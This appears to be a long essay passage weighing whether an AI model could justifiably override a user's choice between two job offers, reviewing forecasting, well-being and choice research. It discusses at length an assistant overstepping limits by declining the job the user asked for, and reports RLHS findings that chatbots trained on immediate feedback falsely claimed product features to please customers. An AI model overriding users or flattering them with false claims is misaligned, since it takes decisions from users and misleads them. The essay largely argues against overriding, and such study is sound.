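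The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended parents' authority partly as a wager that their children will later see its wisdom. John Rawls was more suspicious of later approval. He imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment changes a patient's beliefs so that the patient endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment, and he denied that this approval would justify the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses such approval too quickly, since all our values have causes and a good education also produces people who are glad of it. But Howard agrees that predicted approval can't justify a decision by itself.

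People often come to prefer whatever is still available to them. An override takes an option away, so the user may learn to like the $80,000 job because it is the one they have left. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students grew fonder of their prints when they could not swap them, and a user who can't get the other offer back is in a similar position. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that AI systems help shape what their users come to value. An assistant that talks to the user every day after the override could encourage the approval it later cites in its defence.

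Such approval is weak evidence that an override was right. Suppose users approve of 90% of the overrides that were right and 80% of those that were wrong. If an override had a 50% chance of being right, the user's approval would raise that chance to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Disapproval would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 33% (0.1 ÷ 0.3).

The user may also approve of the result but not the decision. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be delighted with the money and still think the parent was wrong to risk the fund.

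Howard proposes that the case for intervening is stronger if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted being left alone. If the user would be glad of either option, or would regret either, their future attitudes can't settle the choice. Howard applies this test mainly to parents, whose authority to decide for a young child is not in question. The case of a user who has given a clear instruction is different.

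### When regret points to a mistake

Predicted regret is evidence of a mistake if the assistant expects it after one job but not the other, and if it comes from the user having misjudged something they already care about. A forecast that the user will wish at 60 that they had worked less doesn't meet that standard. The wish may reflect how people at that age tend to look back, and the user might have regretted something about the $80,000 job too.

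A more convincing case would be a user who has twice taken jobs that left little time for sleep. Both times they wrote within months that they regretted it because they were too tired to enjoy their children, and they still said so years later. Enjoying their children matters to them as much as ever, but they have not mentioned it while comparing the two offers. An assistant with those messages has good reason to think the user is about to rank the wrong job first. It can also show them the messages before they decide.

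## Whether an assistant can forecast feelings better

A user who has twice regretted jobs that left little time for sleep, and has written about it, gives an assistant unusually good evidence. For most users considering a new job, the assistant will have to forecast their feelings from weaker evidence. According to Premise 3, it can still do this better than they can.

### What the forecast must get right

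The assistant needs to know how this user would feel in both the $140,000 job and the $80,000 job, although the user will take only one. Its forecasts must also be accurate enough to show that the user has ranked the options wrongly, and the real difference between two options is often small. Even getting tenure rather than missing it made a difference of only about half a point.

Suppose the $80,000 job would make the user happier by half a point, and the assistant's forecast for each job has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the assistant will rank the right job first only about 64% of the time. An error shared by both forecasts does not change their order, so an assistant could be bad at guessing how happy people are but good at comparing their options, or the reverse.

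An assistant can override a user only when the two disagree. Suppose that in 100 choices between two options, the assistant picks the better option 70 times and the user 60 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 46 choices, and the assistant will be right in 28 of those and the user in 18. Although the assistant is clearly the better forecaster, it would still pick the worse option in 39% of the cases where it overrode the user.

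### Other people's reactions

The best evidence that an outsider can have an advantage comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and three colleagues asked undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw the man's profile and photograph. Others learned only how much a woman they had never met had enjoyed her date with him. The second group made more accurate predictions.

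In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel on receiving negative feedback about their personality from a peer. Some read the feedback in full, while others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving it. Again, those who knew the stranger's reaction predicted more accurately. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports an improvement of 30 to 60 percent. The samples were small, with 25 women in the dating experiment and 88 students in the other.

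A stranger's report of an experience has an advantage over imagining it, because the report already includes the effects that people leave out of their forecasts through immune neglect and focalism. Gilbert also thinks people exaggerate how much they differ from one another. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* that an alien who knew one person's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the species. He also says, in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, that people tend to live and work near others who share their tastes.

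Both groups of women expected better predictions from the profile and photograph, and afterwards both said they would want them for their next date. According to Time, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate those predictions were.

An assistant might have access to thousands of reports from people who have done a job like the one on offer, but it can share them with the user. The experiments therefore give more support to informing users than to overriding them. A defender of overriding can reply that users will ignore the reports, as Gilbert's participants would have liked to. That is a real problem, though some users will have a good reason to ignore them, such as a medical condition that makes short nights unusually hard or easy.

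The events in these experiments also lasted only minutes, and nobody had to weigh one good thing against another. Almost everyone prefers an enjoyable date to a dull one and more sleep to less, but people agree much less about how many hours of sleep $60,000 is worth. A report from one former employee who loved the $140,000 job might reflect an attitude to money that the user does not share.

### A person's own past ratings

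A machine can also forecast someone's feelings from their earlier ratings. Takano and Ehring (2023), in *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process*, compared people's forecasts with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that keeps a running estimate and corrects it after each new observation. In its simplest form, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (latest rating − old estimate)

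*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the filter moves its estimate toward each new rating. If the filter predicted a mood of 5, the person reported 7 and *K* is 0.3, the next estimate is 5.6. The filter uses a larger *K* when moods themselves change a lot, and a smaller one when the ratings are mostly noise.

Participants repeatedly rated how they felt and forecast how they would feel later. In two studies, with 62 and 87 people forecasting one to three hours ahead, the filter's errors were modestly smaller than the participants', by 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations. In a third study, of 91 people forecasting one minute ahead, the filter was not clearly more accurate. People showed projection bias, which here means using too large a *K*.

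The filter predicted people's moods better than they did, although it had no information about what they were about to do. But it did so only over a few hours, and for moods that people had rated repeatedly. For a user choosing between two job offers, it could only forecast that they would feel roughly as they had lately, whichever job they took. A method can therefore predict people's feelings better than they do and still be useless for ranking their options.

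People already predict well which of their ordinary days will feel better or worse. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, the main error in daily forecasts was that people slightly overestimated both positive and negative feeling. An assistant could correct this by lowering every forecast slightly, but that wouldn't change how the days rank.

Northeastern Global News' *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026) describes a pilot study by the psychologist Joshua Curtiss, in which 34 people with emotional disorders rated their contentedness, cheerfulness, sadness and anxiousness five times a day for two weeks. Curtiss gave each person's ratings to about half a dozen models, from a simple average to a neural network. When predicting feelings about a day ahead, models fitted to the individual were more accurate than the average of all the patients, though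 no method was best for everyone. Shane Pracar, also of Northeastern, spoke on the same subject in *Predicting the Peaks and Valleys* (2026), at a psychology convention in Barcelona that May.

The group average is an easy benchmark to beat, since someone who is usually sad will usually be sadder than average tomorrow. Curtiss did not report a comparison with the patients' own forecasts, which is necessary to support premise 3. He also doubts that such models can forecast very far ahead. He says he has no way of knowing whether someone will get frustrating news about their job three weeks from now, and he thinks forecasting one or two weeks ahead is a more realistic aim than forecasting for a Tuesday next year.

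More data does not guarantee better forecasts. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* combined data from people's phones, repeated self-reports and information about their social networks. On average, its models explained only 6% of the variation in a person's mood. The models explained 30% of the variation in negative feelings for the most predictable participant, but did worse than a baseline for some others.

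In *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) studied essays and lists of feeling words that people had written over time. They found evidence that estimating a writer's present feelings and forecasting how those feelings will change depend on different information. So even if an assistant can tell from an email that its user is exhausted today, it may not be able to forecast how exhausted they would be after a year in a different job.

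### Language models and life satisfaction

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four language models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. Ordinary regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other answers from the same survey.

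All four models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, the people it would be most important for an assistant to help. The models overestimated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and three of the four overestimated the benefit of education. They underestimated the importance of income and of how free people felt to run their own lives. An assistant with that last bias would underestimate how much it harms a user to have a machine make their decisions.

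The researchers suspected that the models were judging influences by their wording. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers about invented influences on life satisfaction, such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. The papers claimed that one influence was good for people and the other bad. The researchers then asked about new influences whose wording fell between the two. Three of the models' predictions changed gradually with the wording, although nothing they had read covered the cases in between. A model that works this way might rate the $140,000 job lower because people write so much about burnout, regardless of what the job is actually like.

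Those models are now old. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer ones on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, but they slightly exaggerated the difference. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.22 points more life satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 points more in the models' predictions. The two studies measured the role of income differently, so their results may not conflict. Still, a developer could not assume that a correction for one generation of models would suit the next.

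Powdthavee's main finding is that the models' predictions varied less than people's actual answers. Within an income group, the standard deviation of people's answers averaged 2.17 points. For the models' predictions it was between 0.86 and 1.64, or 24% to 60% lower. The models did reproduce much of the pattern in the spread, including the greater variation among poorer people.

This compression is a serious fault if researchers want to use a model's answers in place of a survey, but it is less clearly a fault in a forecast. A good forecaster who knows little about someone should predict something close to the average, because a more extreme guess will usually be less accurate. If the profiles contained enough information to explain a quarter of the variance in life satisfaction, the best possible predictions would be spread only half as widely as the real answers. Compression on this scale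 is therefore compatible with sensible forecasting. But it means the assistant's forecast is mostly about people like the user, so a user who differs from them in some way that matters has more reason to trust their own forecast.

### What a choice changes

In both studies, models predicted how satisfied people already were, which those people could report themselves. The user wants to know what would change if they took one job instead of the other, and a model that predicts current satisfaction very well can still get that wrong.

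Suppose that half of all workers sleep soundly and half sleep lightly. Both groups rate their lives at 7 in the $80,000 job. In the $140,000 job, sound sleepers would rate their lives at 8 and light sleepers at 5. Most light sleepers avoid the $140,000 job or soon leave it, so 90% of the people in it are sound sleepers.

| | $80,000 job | $140,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sleepers | 7 | 8 |
| Light sleepers | 7 | 5 |
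| Average of the people in the job | 7 | 7.7 |
| Average if jobs were assigned at random | 7 | 6.5 |

A model trained on data from people in each job would correctly predict that those with the higher salary are 0.7 points more satisfied. But if it advised a light sleeper to take the $140,000 job, following that advice would make them 2 points less satisfied. Treating the 0.7-point difference as the job's effect would be wrong for the average worker too, because the difference comes from who ends up in the job.

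Powdthavee also ran an experiment that comes closer to the user's question. He took the profiles of 2,000 people and had Claude Sonnet 5 predict each person's life satisfaction at all ten income levels, keeping the rest of the profile the same. Raising the income greatly raised the average prediction. But nobody gave these people more money, so there are no actual reports of life satisfaction to compare with the predictions. Powdthavee wanted to find out where the spread in the model's predictions came from, and he did not present them as forecasts of what a pay rise would do.

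Better evidence about a choice would come from studies that use random assignment, as when a university randomly assigned students to dormitories, or that follow the same people as they change jobs. Even those studies measure an average effect, which may differ from the effect on the user. The user could also run a small experiment by sleeping six hours a night for two weeks and, like Curtiss's patients, rating their mood several times a day. This would measure the user's own response, but not the effects of the salary or the next three years.

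### Feedback with hindsight

Many assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. People usually give these ratings straight after a conversation, before they know how the advice will turn out, so a rating partly reflects a forecast. The assistant can raise its rating by making that forecast more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem and proposes training on ratings that people give with hindsight.

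They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. In a simplified form, these are

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a way things might turn out, and *U*(*s*) is how good that outcome is by the user's own preferences. The user's beliefs after the conversation give the probabilities *b*(*s*), while *p*(*s*) comes from a separate model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant told the user. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Getting one is worth 1, and buying the wrong one is worth −1. A chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that the claim is true. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set does not have 8K.

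The training method follows from this:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or buys nothing.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing that the television does not have 8K.
4. An evaluator, who now knows the outcome, says which of two conversations was better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce conversations like the better one.

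During training, another language model acted as both customer and evaluator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfect, because a chatbot gains nothing by flattering a customer if the world model does not rely on the chatbot's claims. When they used the small chatbot model itself to simulate the outcomes, the method worked almost as well.

They scored the results by what they call true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase does not meet the customer's requirement. If it does, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.8. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. One chatbot ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility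 of −0.71. The same model trained with partial hindsight had lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher true utility, at 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people. Each participant shopped with one chatbot, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement they had received, and rated the chatbot again. The researchers counted a decision to return the product as regret.

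| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so a company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

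True utility measures whether customers got what they asked for, not whether the shopper would have been just as happy without 8K. *U* is the same in both formulas, and only the probabilities change. The result therefore doesn't support premise 3, even though simulating outcomes serves people better than relying on their immediate reactions. The method corrects beliefs to help satisfy a stated preference, like the clerk who books the faster train. In the job case, it would stop an assistant from telling the user that the $140,000 job starts at nine when it starts at five.

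The world model also had an easy task, because it only had to look up whether a television had a given feature. To extend the method to feelings, developers would need a model that could simulate how the user will feel after a year of sleeping too little. Hindsight training cannot provide that ability because it requires a model that already has it. The results for ordinary training suggest that an assistant may contribute to its user's forecasting errors.

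### Whether people are better off with the advice

If assistants already knew better than users what would make those users happy, people who took their advice should end up happier. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The rest talked to it about their hobbies.

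Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. People followed it about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people use some judgment, since few adopt an AI system's moral advice when it comes with bad reasons. Even so, an assistant that only offers the user a forecast about the two jobs may strongly influence what they do.

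The advice did not make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps those who were ready to make a change were more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

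Some participants talked to a version of the model that had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than participants whose version lacked this information. This is the most encouraging result for premise 3 because it suggests that knowing more about a person helps. But even this group did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

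The trial is only an indirect test because GPT-4o was giving advice and did not have to forecast anyone's feelings. There was also only one conversation, and three weeks is too short for most career advice to show benefits. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o. Luettgau and colleagues had no group without a conversation, so both kinds of conversation might have helped a little or not at all. Their result shows that people's willingness to follow an assistant is no evidence that it forecasts their feelings well, but it does not show that assistants forecast feelings badly.

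*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an experiment by Soh and colleagues, who had people reflect on their career plans for four days, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their plans. They may have noticed real problems, or the conversations may have made them doubt good plans. An assistant that caused such doubts might later take them as a sign that the user had never really wanted the $140,000 job.

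### Meeting a future self

Some researchers have tried to make forecasts more vivid instead of more accurate. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job in another city. Most of them spoke for at least seven minutes with one or more AI avatars of themselves 30 years older. Each avatar had an aged version of the participant's face and a copy of their voice, and described the life that had followed from choosing one of the options. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

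Meeting a single avatar seemed to make people more likely to choose its option. Of the 38 participants who met an avatar that had taken their first option, seven switched to it, compared with three of the 37 in the control group. The results for the second option were similar, but differences of about four people could easily be due to chance. The effect was clearer when participants met an avatar for each option, with 34.2% changing their minds, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Another group met a third avatar who had taken an option that the AI had invented, and 20.0% chose that option. Only 2.7% of the control group switched to something outside their original two.

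The avatars did not measurably reduce people's inner conflict about the decision or increase their sense of control more than ordinary reflection did. Participants valued hearing about achievements and overall satisfaction with life more than day-to-day feelings. This fits Kahneman's later view of what people want, and it suggests that many users would not choose to rely mainly on an assistant's forecast of their moods.

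The researchers did not check whether the avatars' stories were likely to come true, and they did not measure anyone's well-being later. They designed every avatar to describe a version of its life that had gone well, and they call the avatars simulations, not prophecies. Participants changed their plans after hearing these stories. An avatar that described three happy years in the $80,000 job could persuade the user in the same way, even if the assistant had no idea which job would suit them.

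## Choices made for reasons other than satisfaction

A forecast that the user will be less happy in the $140,000 job counts against the job only if they wanted it in order to be happy. Premise 4 is that they did. Kahneman eventually gave up on experienced utility partly because people seemed to want something else, and philosophers had been making a similar point for decades with the experience machine thought experiment.

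### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know that it wasn't happening. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He thought we have good reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we are doing them. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank could hardly be.

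Anyone who cared only about their feelings would plug into Nozick's experience machine, since it offers better feelings than life outside. But people may refuse for reasons other than valuing reality, such as fear that the machine will break down or a preference for the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second reason, known as the status quo objection. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to leave. About half preferred to stay. If contact with reality mattered to everyone as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

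The objection weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't defeat it. Status quo bias can't explain why the other half wanted to leave, although some of them may have hoped for a happier life outside. Someone who turns down greater pleasure to keep the life they have is still choosing something other than pleasure. Whether that choice reflects a bias or a kind of loyalty depends on what one thinks people ought to want.

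The experience machine thought experiment shows that people can knowingly prefer a life with worse feelings, but not how often they do. Benjamin and colleagues note that such thought experiments involve extreme situations and a broader idea of happiness than surveys measure. They asked about more ordinary choices, including the one between the two jobs.

### Choosing against one's own forecast

They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They wrote 13 scenarios with two options each and gave each person one to ten of them. Most people said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

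The same person says at the same moment which job would make them happier and which they would take, so a difference between the two answers is not a forecasting error. Someone who expects to be happier in the $80,000 job but would take the higher-paying one may be wrong about their happiness, but that forecast isn't the reason for their choice.

People's choices matched their forecasts 83% of the time, which is good evidence that expected happiness matters a great deal. In the other 17% of answers, people did not choose the option they expected to make them happier, which is a problem for premise 4.

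| | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose it | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Happier with more money, would choose it | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose the money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with more money, would choose the sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In each group, roughly three in ten of those who would take the $140,000 job expected to be happier in the other one. An assistant that warned them they would be less happy would be telling them something they already believed. The Cornell figures leave out the 8% of students who expected to be equally happy in either job.

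Almost everyone who chose against their own forecast took the money. If people had just been answering carelessly, they would have departed from their forecasts in both directions about equally. As a check, the researchers included a choice between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, where little matters except enjoyment. Only 5% of students picked the fruit they expected to make them less happy, and they favoured neither fruit.

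The gap was much wider for some decisions that students actually face. Benjamin and colleagues described two summer internships, one fascinating but useless for a career and the other boring but helpful for getting a job. Here 35% of students expected to be happier with the fascinating one but would choose the boring one. When choosing a college, 22% would go to a highly selective one in the countryside although they expected to be happier at a slightly less renowned one with a better social life. If they won front-row concert tickets for the night of a close friend's birthday dinner, 15% would keep their promise to attend the dinner even though they expected the concert to make them happier.

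Some of the choices that went against people's expected happiness were less admirable. Denver patients imagined driving to a concert and seeing a truck hit a parked car and drive off. Twelve percent thought they would be happier if they stopped to call the police, but said they would go to the concert anyway.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on 11 aspects of life besides their own happiness, such as health, romance and fun. After allowing for expected happiness, the aspects that best predicted choices were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Each extra point for happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a preference 0.46 points stronger on a six-point scale. The increase was 0.12 points for purpose and 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three.

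Happiness was by far the most important single consideration. It alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised that only to 41%. But these figures are averages that include minor choices, such as the one between an apple and an orange. For the two internships, adding the other aspects raised the figure from 24% to 37%. For the two jobs, purpose had the largest weight after happiness, while control and status had almost none. Premise 4 therefore seems least reliable for important decisions, where someone might think an override was worthwhile.

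### How far to trust the answers

Correcting for imprecision in people's reports of their expected happiness did not shrink the weights on the other factors. Such imprecision could have made purpose seem to matter only because it reflected some of the happiness that the answers missed. The researchers estimated the error by giving 230 of the students the same survey again weeks or months later and comparing their answers. The correction raised the weight on happiness to 0.59, the weight on purpose slightly to 0.13, and the weights on control and family happiness to 0.11 each.

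Asking both questions may also encourage people to give different answers, so some respondents answered only one. Across 13 comparisons, the share of people choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when different people answered each. The survey's design therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the gap.

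The choices were also hypothetical, so the survey doesn't show what people would do if the offer were real. They might turn down the money if they had to live on six hours of sleep, or they might find it harder to refuse with a contract in front of them.

The study probably understates how often people would trade happiness for something else, because it usually offered each choice on only one set of terms. Some Denver patients chose between two careers for an artist at three different salaries. An average of 12% chose against their own forecast at any one salary, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. Likewise, someone who would turn down $140,000 to protect their sleep might accept $200,000, even though they expected the lost sleep to make them less happy.

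The result also depends on the definition of satisfaction. Denver patients chose against their forecast 11% of the time when asked about life satisfaction and 17% of the time when asked about happiness. An assistant that aimed to maximise its users' life satisfaction would therefore still conflict with them, but less often than one that aimed to make them happy.

### A decision with consequences

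*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014) examines a real decision in which medical students, as in the Californian survey, ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. A national system matches students with places, and almost all of them have good reason to rank honestly. Shortly after the 2012 ranking deadline, 561 students reported their top four choices. They rated each hospital from 1 to 100 for how happy they expected to be there and for features such as prestige and location.

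When students expected to be happier at one hospital than another, they had ranked it higher 71% of the time. The figure was 77% for expected life satisfaction, and 80% when they rated each hospital on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. But they weighted the features differently when choosing than when forecasting their happiness. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how likely a hospital would be to come out ahead of another if it were 20 points better on one feature and the same on the rest.

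| 20 points better for | Ranked higher by choice | Ranked higher by expected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% |
| How much it suits the student's partner | 63% | 52% |
| Future career prospects | 65% | 54% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% |

A difference in prestige did not change students' expected happiness but still affected their choices. A partner's wishes also affected their choices, with almost no effect on expected happiness. Some students may have underestimated how much their partner's feelings would affect their own, since living with someone who hates the city is probably unpleasant. In that case, the choice was wiser than the forecast, and an assistant that acted on the forecast would have made things worse.

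The survey also asked how happy the students expected to be in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and in retirement, because a defender of premise 4 could reply that they were giving up some happiness during their training for more of it later. Even with the four periods weighted to fit their choices as closely as possible, total expected happiness matched those choices only 69% of the time and still gave too little weight to prestige and partners.

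Only about 18% of the invited students took part. They reported their rankings before forecasting their happiness, so some may have adjusted their forecasts to justify their rankings, which would have made the gap between the two look smaller than it was. The agreement figures also overstate the support for premise 4 because the better hospital was often better in several ways at once. In 16% of the pairs, one hospital was at least as good as the other on every feature. A student who cared only about prestige would therefore often have chosen, by accident, the hospital where they expected to be happier.

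### What people say they want

In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had 3,358 online workers make a total of over a million hypothetical choices between 126 aspects of well-being. They estimated how much people value one more point of each aspect on a 100-point scale. Family well-being, financial security and health were valued most. The researchers suggest that current theories may give too much importance to abstract goals such as happiness and life satisfaction.

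Those three priorities don't all favor the same job for the user. The $140,000 job offers more financial security, the $80,000 job is probably better for their health, and which is better for their family depends on whether the family needs the money or the user's time more. An assistant couldn't infer which priority matters most to the user from their age or background, because people's priorities varied a lot within demographic groups but not between them.

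Surveys like these don't show why people put health ahead of happiness. They may expect illness to make them miserable, which would be the sort of forecasting error that healthy people made about dialysis. Adler, Dolan and colleagues tested this in *Better the devil you know* (2021) with about 4,000 people in Britain and the United States. Each person chose between two lives of the same length. In one they felt happy but had poor physical health, and in the other they had excellent health but did not feel happy. Other versions replaced happiness with life satisfaction or the feeling that what one does is worthwhile.

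The survey told people that each life would stay as described, so they didn't have to forecast their feelings. When choosing for themselves, British respondents picked the happier or more satisfying life only 50.4% of the time, and Americans 53.7%. In case respondents doubted that someone ill or disabled could be happy, half of them first read a short text explaining that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This raised the share choosing the happy life by about 4 percentage points in Britain and 7 in the United States. When British respondents were choosing for themselves, the effect was only about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

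One paragraph of text may not be enough to change a lifelong belief. But even among the tenth of respondents who thought health mattered least for happiness, an estimated 32% of choices in Britain and 23% in the United States were for the healthy life. Those people can hardly have chosen health for the sake of happiness.

Some of the results support premise 4. Adler and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 13,000 people in which most respondents put well-being ahead of income, career, education and family, with health the only exception. Between 57% and 67% of the British respondents preferred a life high in well-being to one high in income. A user choosing between pay and sleep might well share the majority's preference, but an assistant that assumed so would be wrong about at least a third of these respondents.

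People were also about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the happy life for a friend than for themselves. The difference is small, but it suggests that people who design an assistant to act on others' behalf may give users' happiness more weight than the users would.

### Lay rationalism

The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee attributes people's choices against their own forecasts to lay rationalism, the tendency to give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to factors that seem rational, such as its price or size. In his best-known example, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a bigger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. More people chose the cockroach than expected to enjoy it more than the heart.

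On Hsee's theory, a user chooses the better-paid job although they know they will be less happy, because a salary looks like a serious reason for taking a job and a dislike of early mornings does not. The 2012 survey by Benjamin and colleagues gives this some support. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this fits Hsee's theory, though they think their results could equally explain some of his.

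The chocolate example works because people want nothing from a chocolate except the pleasure of eating it. A job also provides income and affects other people. Lay rationalism might explain why students gave so much weight to a hospital's prestige, but it poorly explains why they considered their partners, or why others kept a promise to a friend. Purpose and family happiness aren't the hard, countable factors that people overrate, according to the theory.

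The theory also can't establish premise 4 without assuming it. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Hsee could interpret these choices as mistakes because he judged them by the experience they would bring. By that standard, a user who takes a tiring job to pay for a parent's care has made a mistake, but premise 4 has to show that the standard applies to that user.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any choices they had made against their own forecasts, only 7% said these were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were thinking of their family and friends, or of long-term goals. These answers aren't conclusive, because someone influenced by lay rationalism would also defend their choice. In 28% of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other, which suggests weak will. Leaving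 out those cases didn't change the main results, but an assistant could reasonably raise such a conflict with a user who said something similar.

In 2008, the economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel argued that neither choices nor experience can measure welfare alone. People can choose badly because they fail to foresee how well they will adapt, but because they do adapt, measures of their experience can miss losses that matter to them. If dialysis patients are in nearly as good a mood as everyone else, a health service that counted only moods would have little reason to prevent kidney failure, and hardly anyone, including the patients, would agree with that. They concluded that judgments of welfare have to draw on both choices and experience, in proportions that depend on the case.

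Their argument suggests using other people's reports to judge how tired each job will make the user, and the user's own choice to judge how much that tiredness matters.

### When someone else makes the choice

Even if the user cared only about their feelings, an override might not make them feel the way the assistant predicted. The assistant predicted how they would feel in the $80,000 job, but they would be in that job after an assistant had turned down the one they asked for.

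Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, explain the difficulty with an example from two other economists. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she would feel guilty about taking it, so she always splits it equally. If somebody else gave her everything, she would be delighted. Anyone who watched her choose would wrongly conclude that she preferred equal shares however they came about. Letting her delegate the decision wouldn't help, because she would feel just as guilty about handing it to someone who was sure to favour her.

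More formally, let *X* be the set of options open to a person and *x* the one they end up with. If the act of choosing matters to them, their well-being depends on both and can be written *U*(*X*, *x*). Their choices reveal which *x* they prefer from a given *X*. Now add any amount *W*(*X*) that depends only on which options are open:

*U*(*X*, *x*) + *W*(*X*)

The extra amount is the same for every option in the set, so the person would make the same choices. Those choices therefore can't show how much better or worse off they would be with a different set of options.

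Suppose the user has offers for an $80,000 job and a $140,000 job. The value of picking the $80,000 job themselves is *U*({80, 140}, 80). If the assistant has already declined the $140,000 job, the value of taking the $80,000 job is *U*({80}, 80). The assistant would need the second value to know whether an override would leave the user better off, but no amount of watching the user choose between jobs would reveal it.

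People could sometimes be better off when an assistant decides for them. In an online experiment, 2,365 people divided a few dollars with a partner or had a computer do it for them, and rated feelings such as guilt, pride and satisfaction. Bernheim and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, and expressed the results in dollars. On average, people were better off with a given division when the computer had chosen it, by $1.03 for less equal divisions and $0.37 for more equal ones. A user who feels torn between earning more and seeing their children might be similarly relieved if someone else decided.

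But in that version people didn't know what the computer had turned down. When they did know, the benefit for the more equal divisions fell to $0.17, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the benefit for the less equal ones was still $0.76. A user whose assistant has declined a $140,000 job will also know what it turned down.

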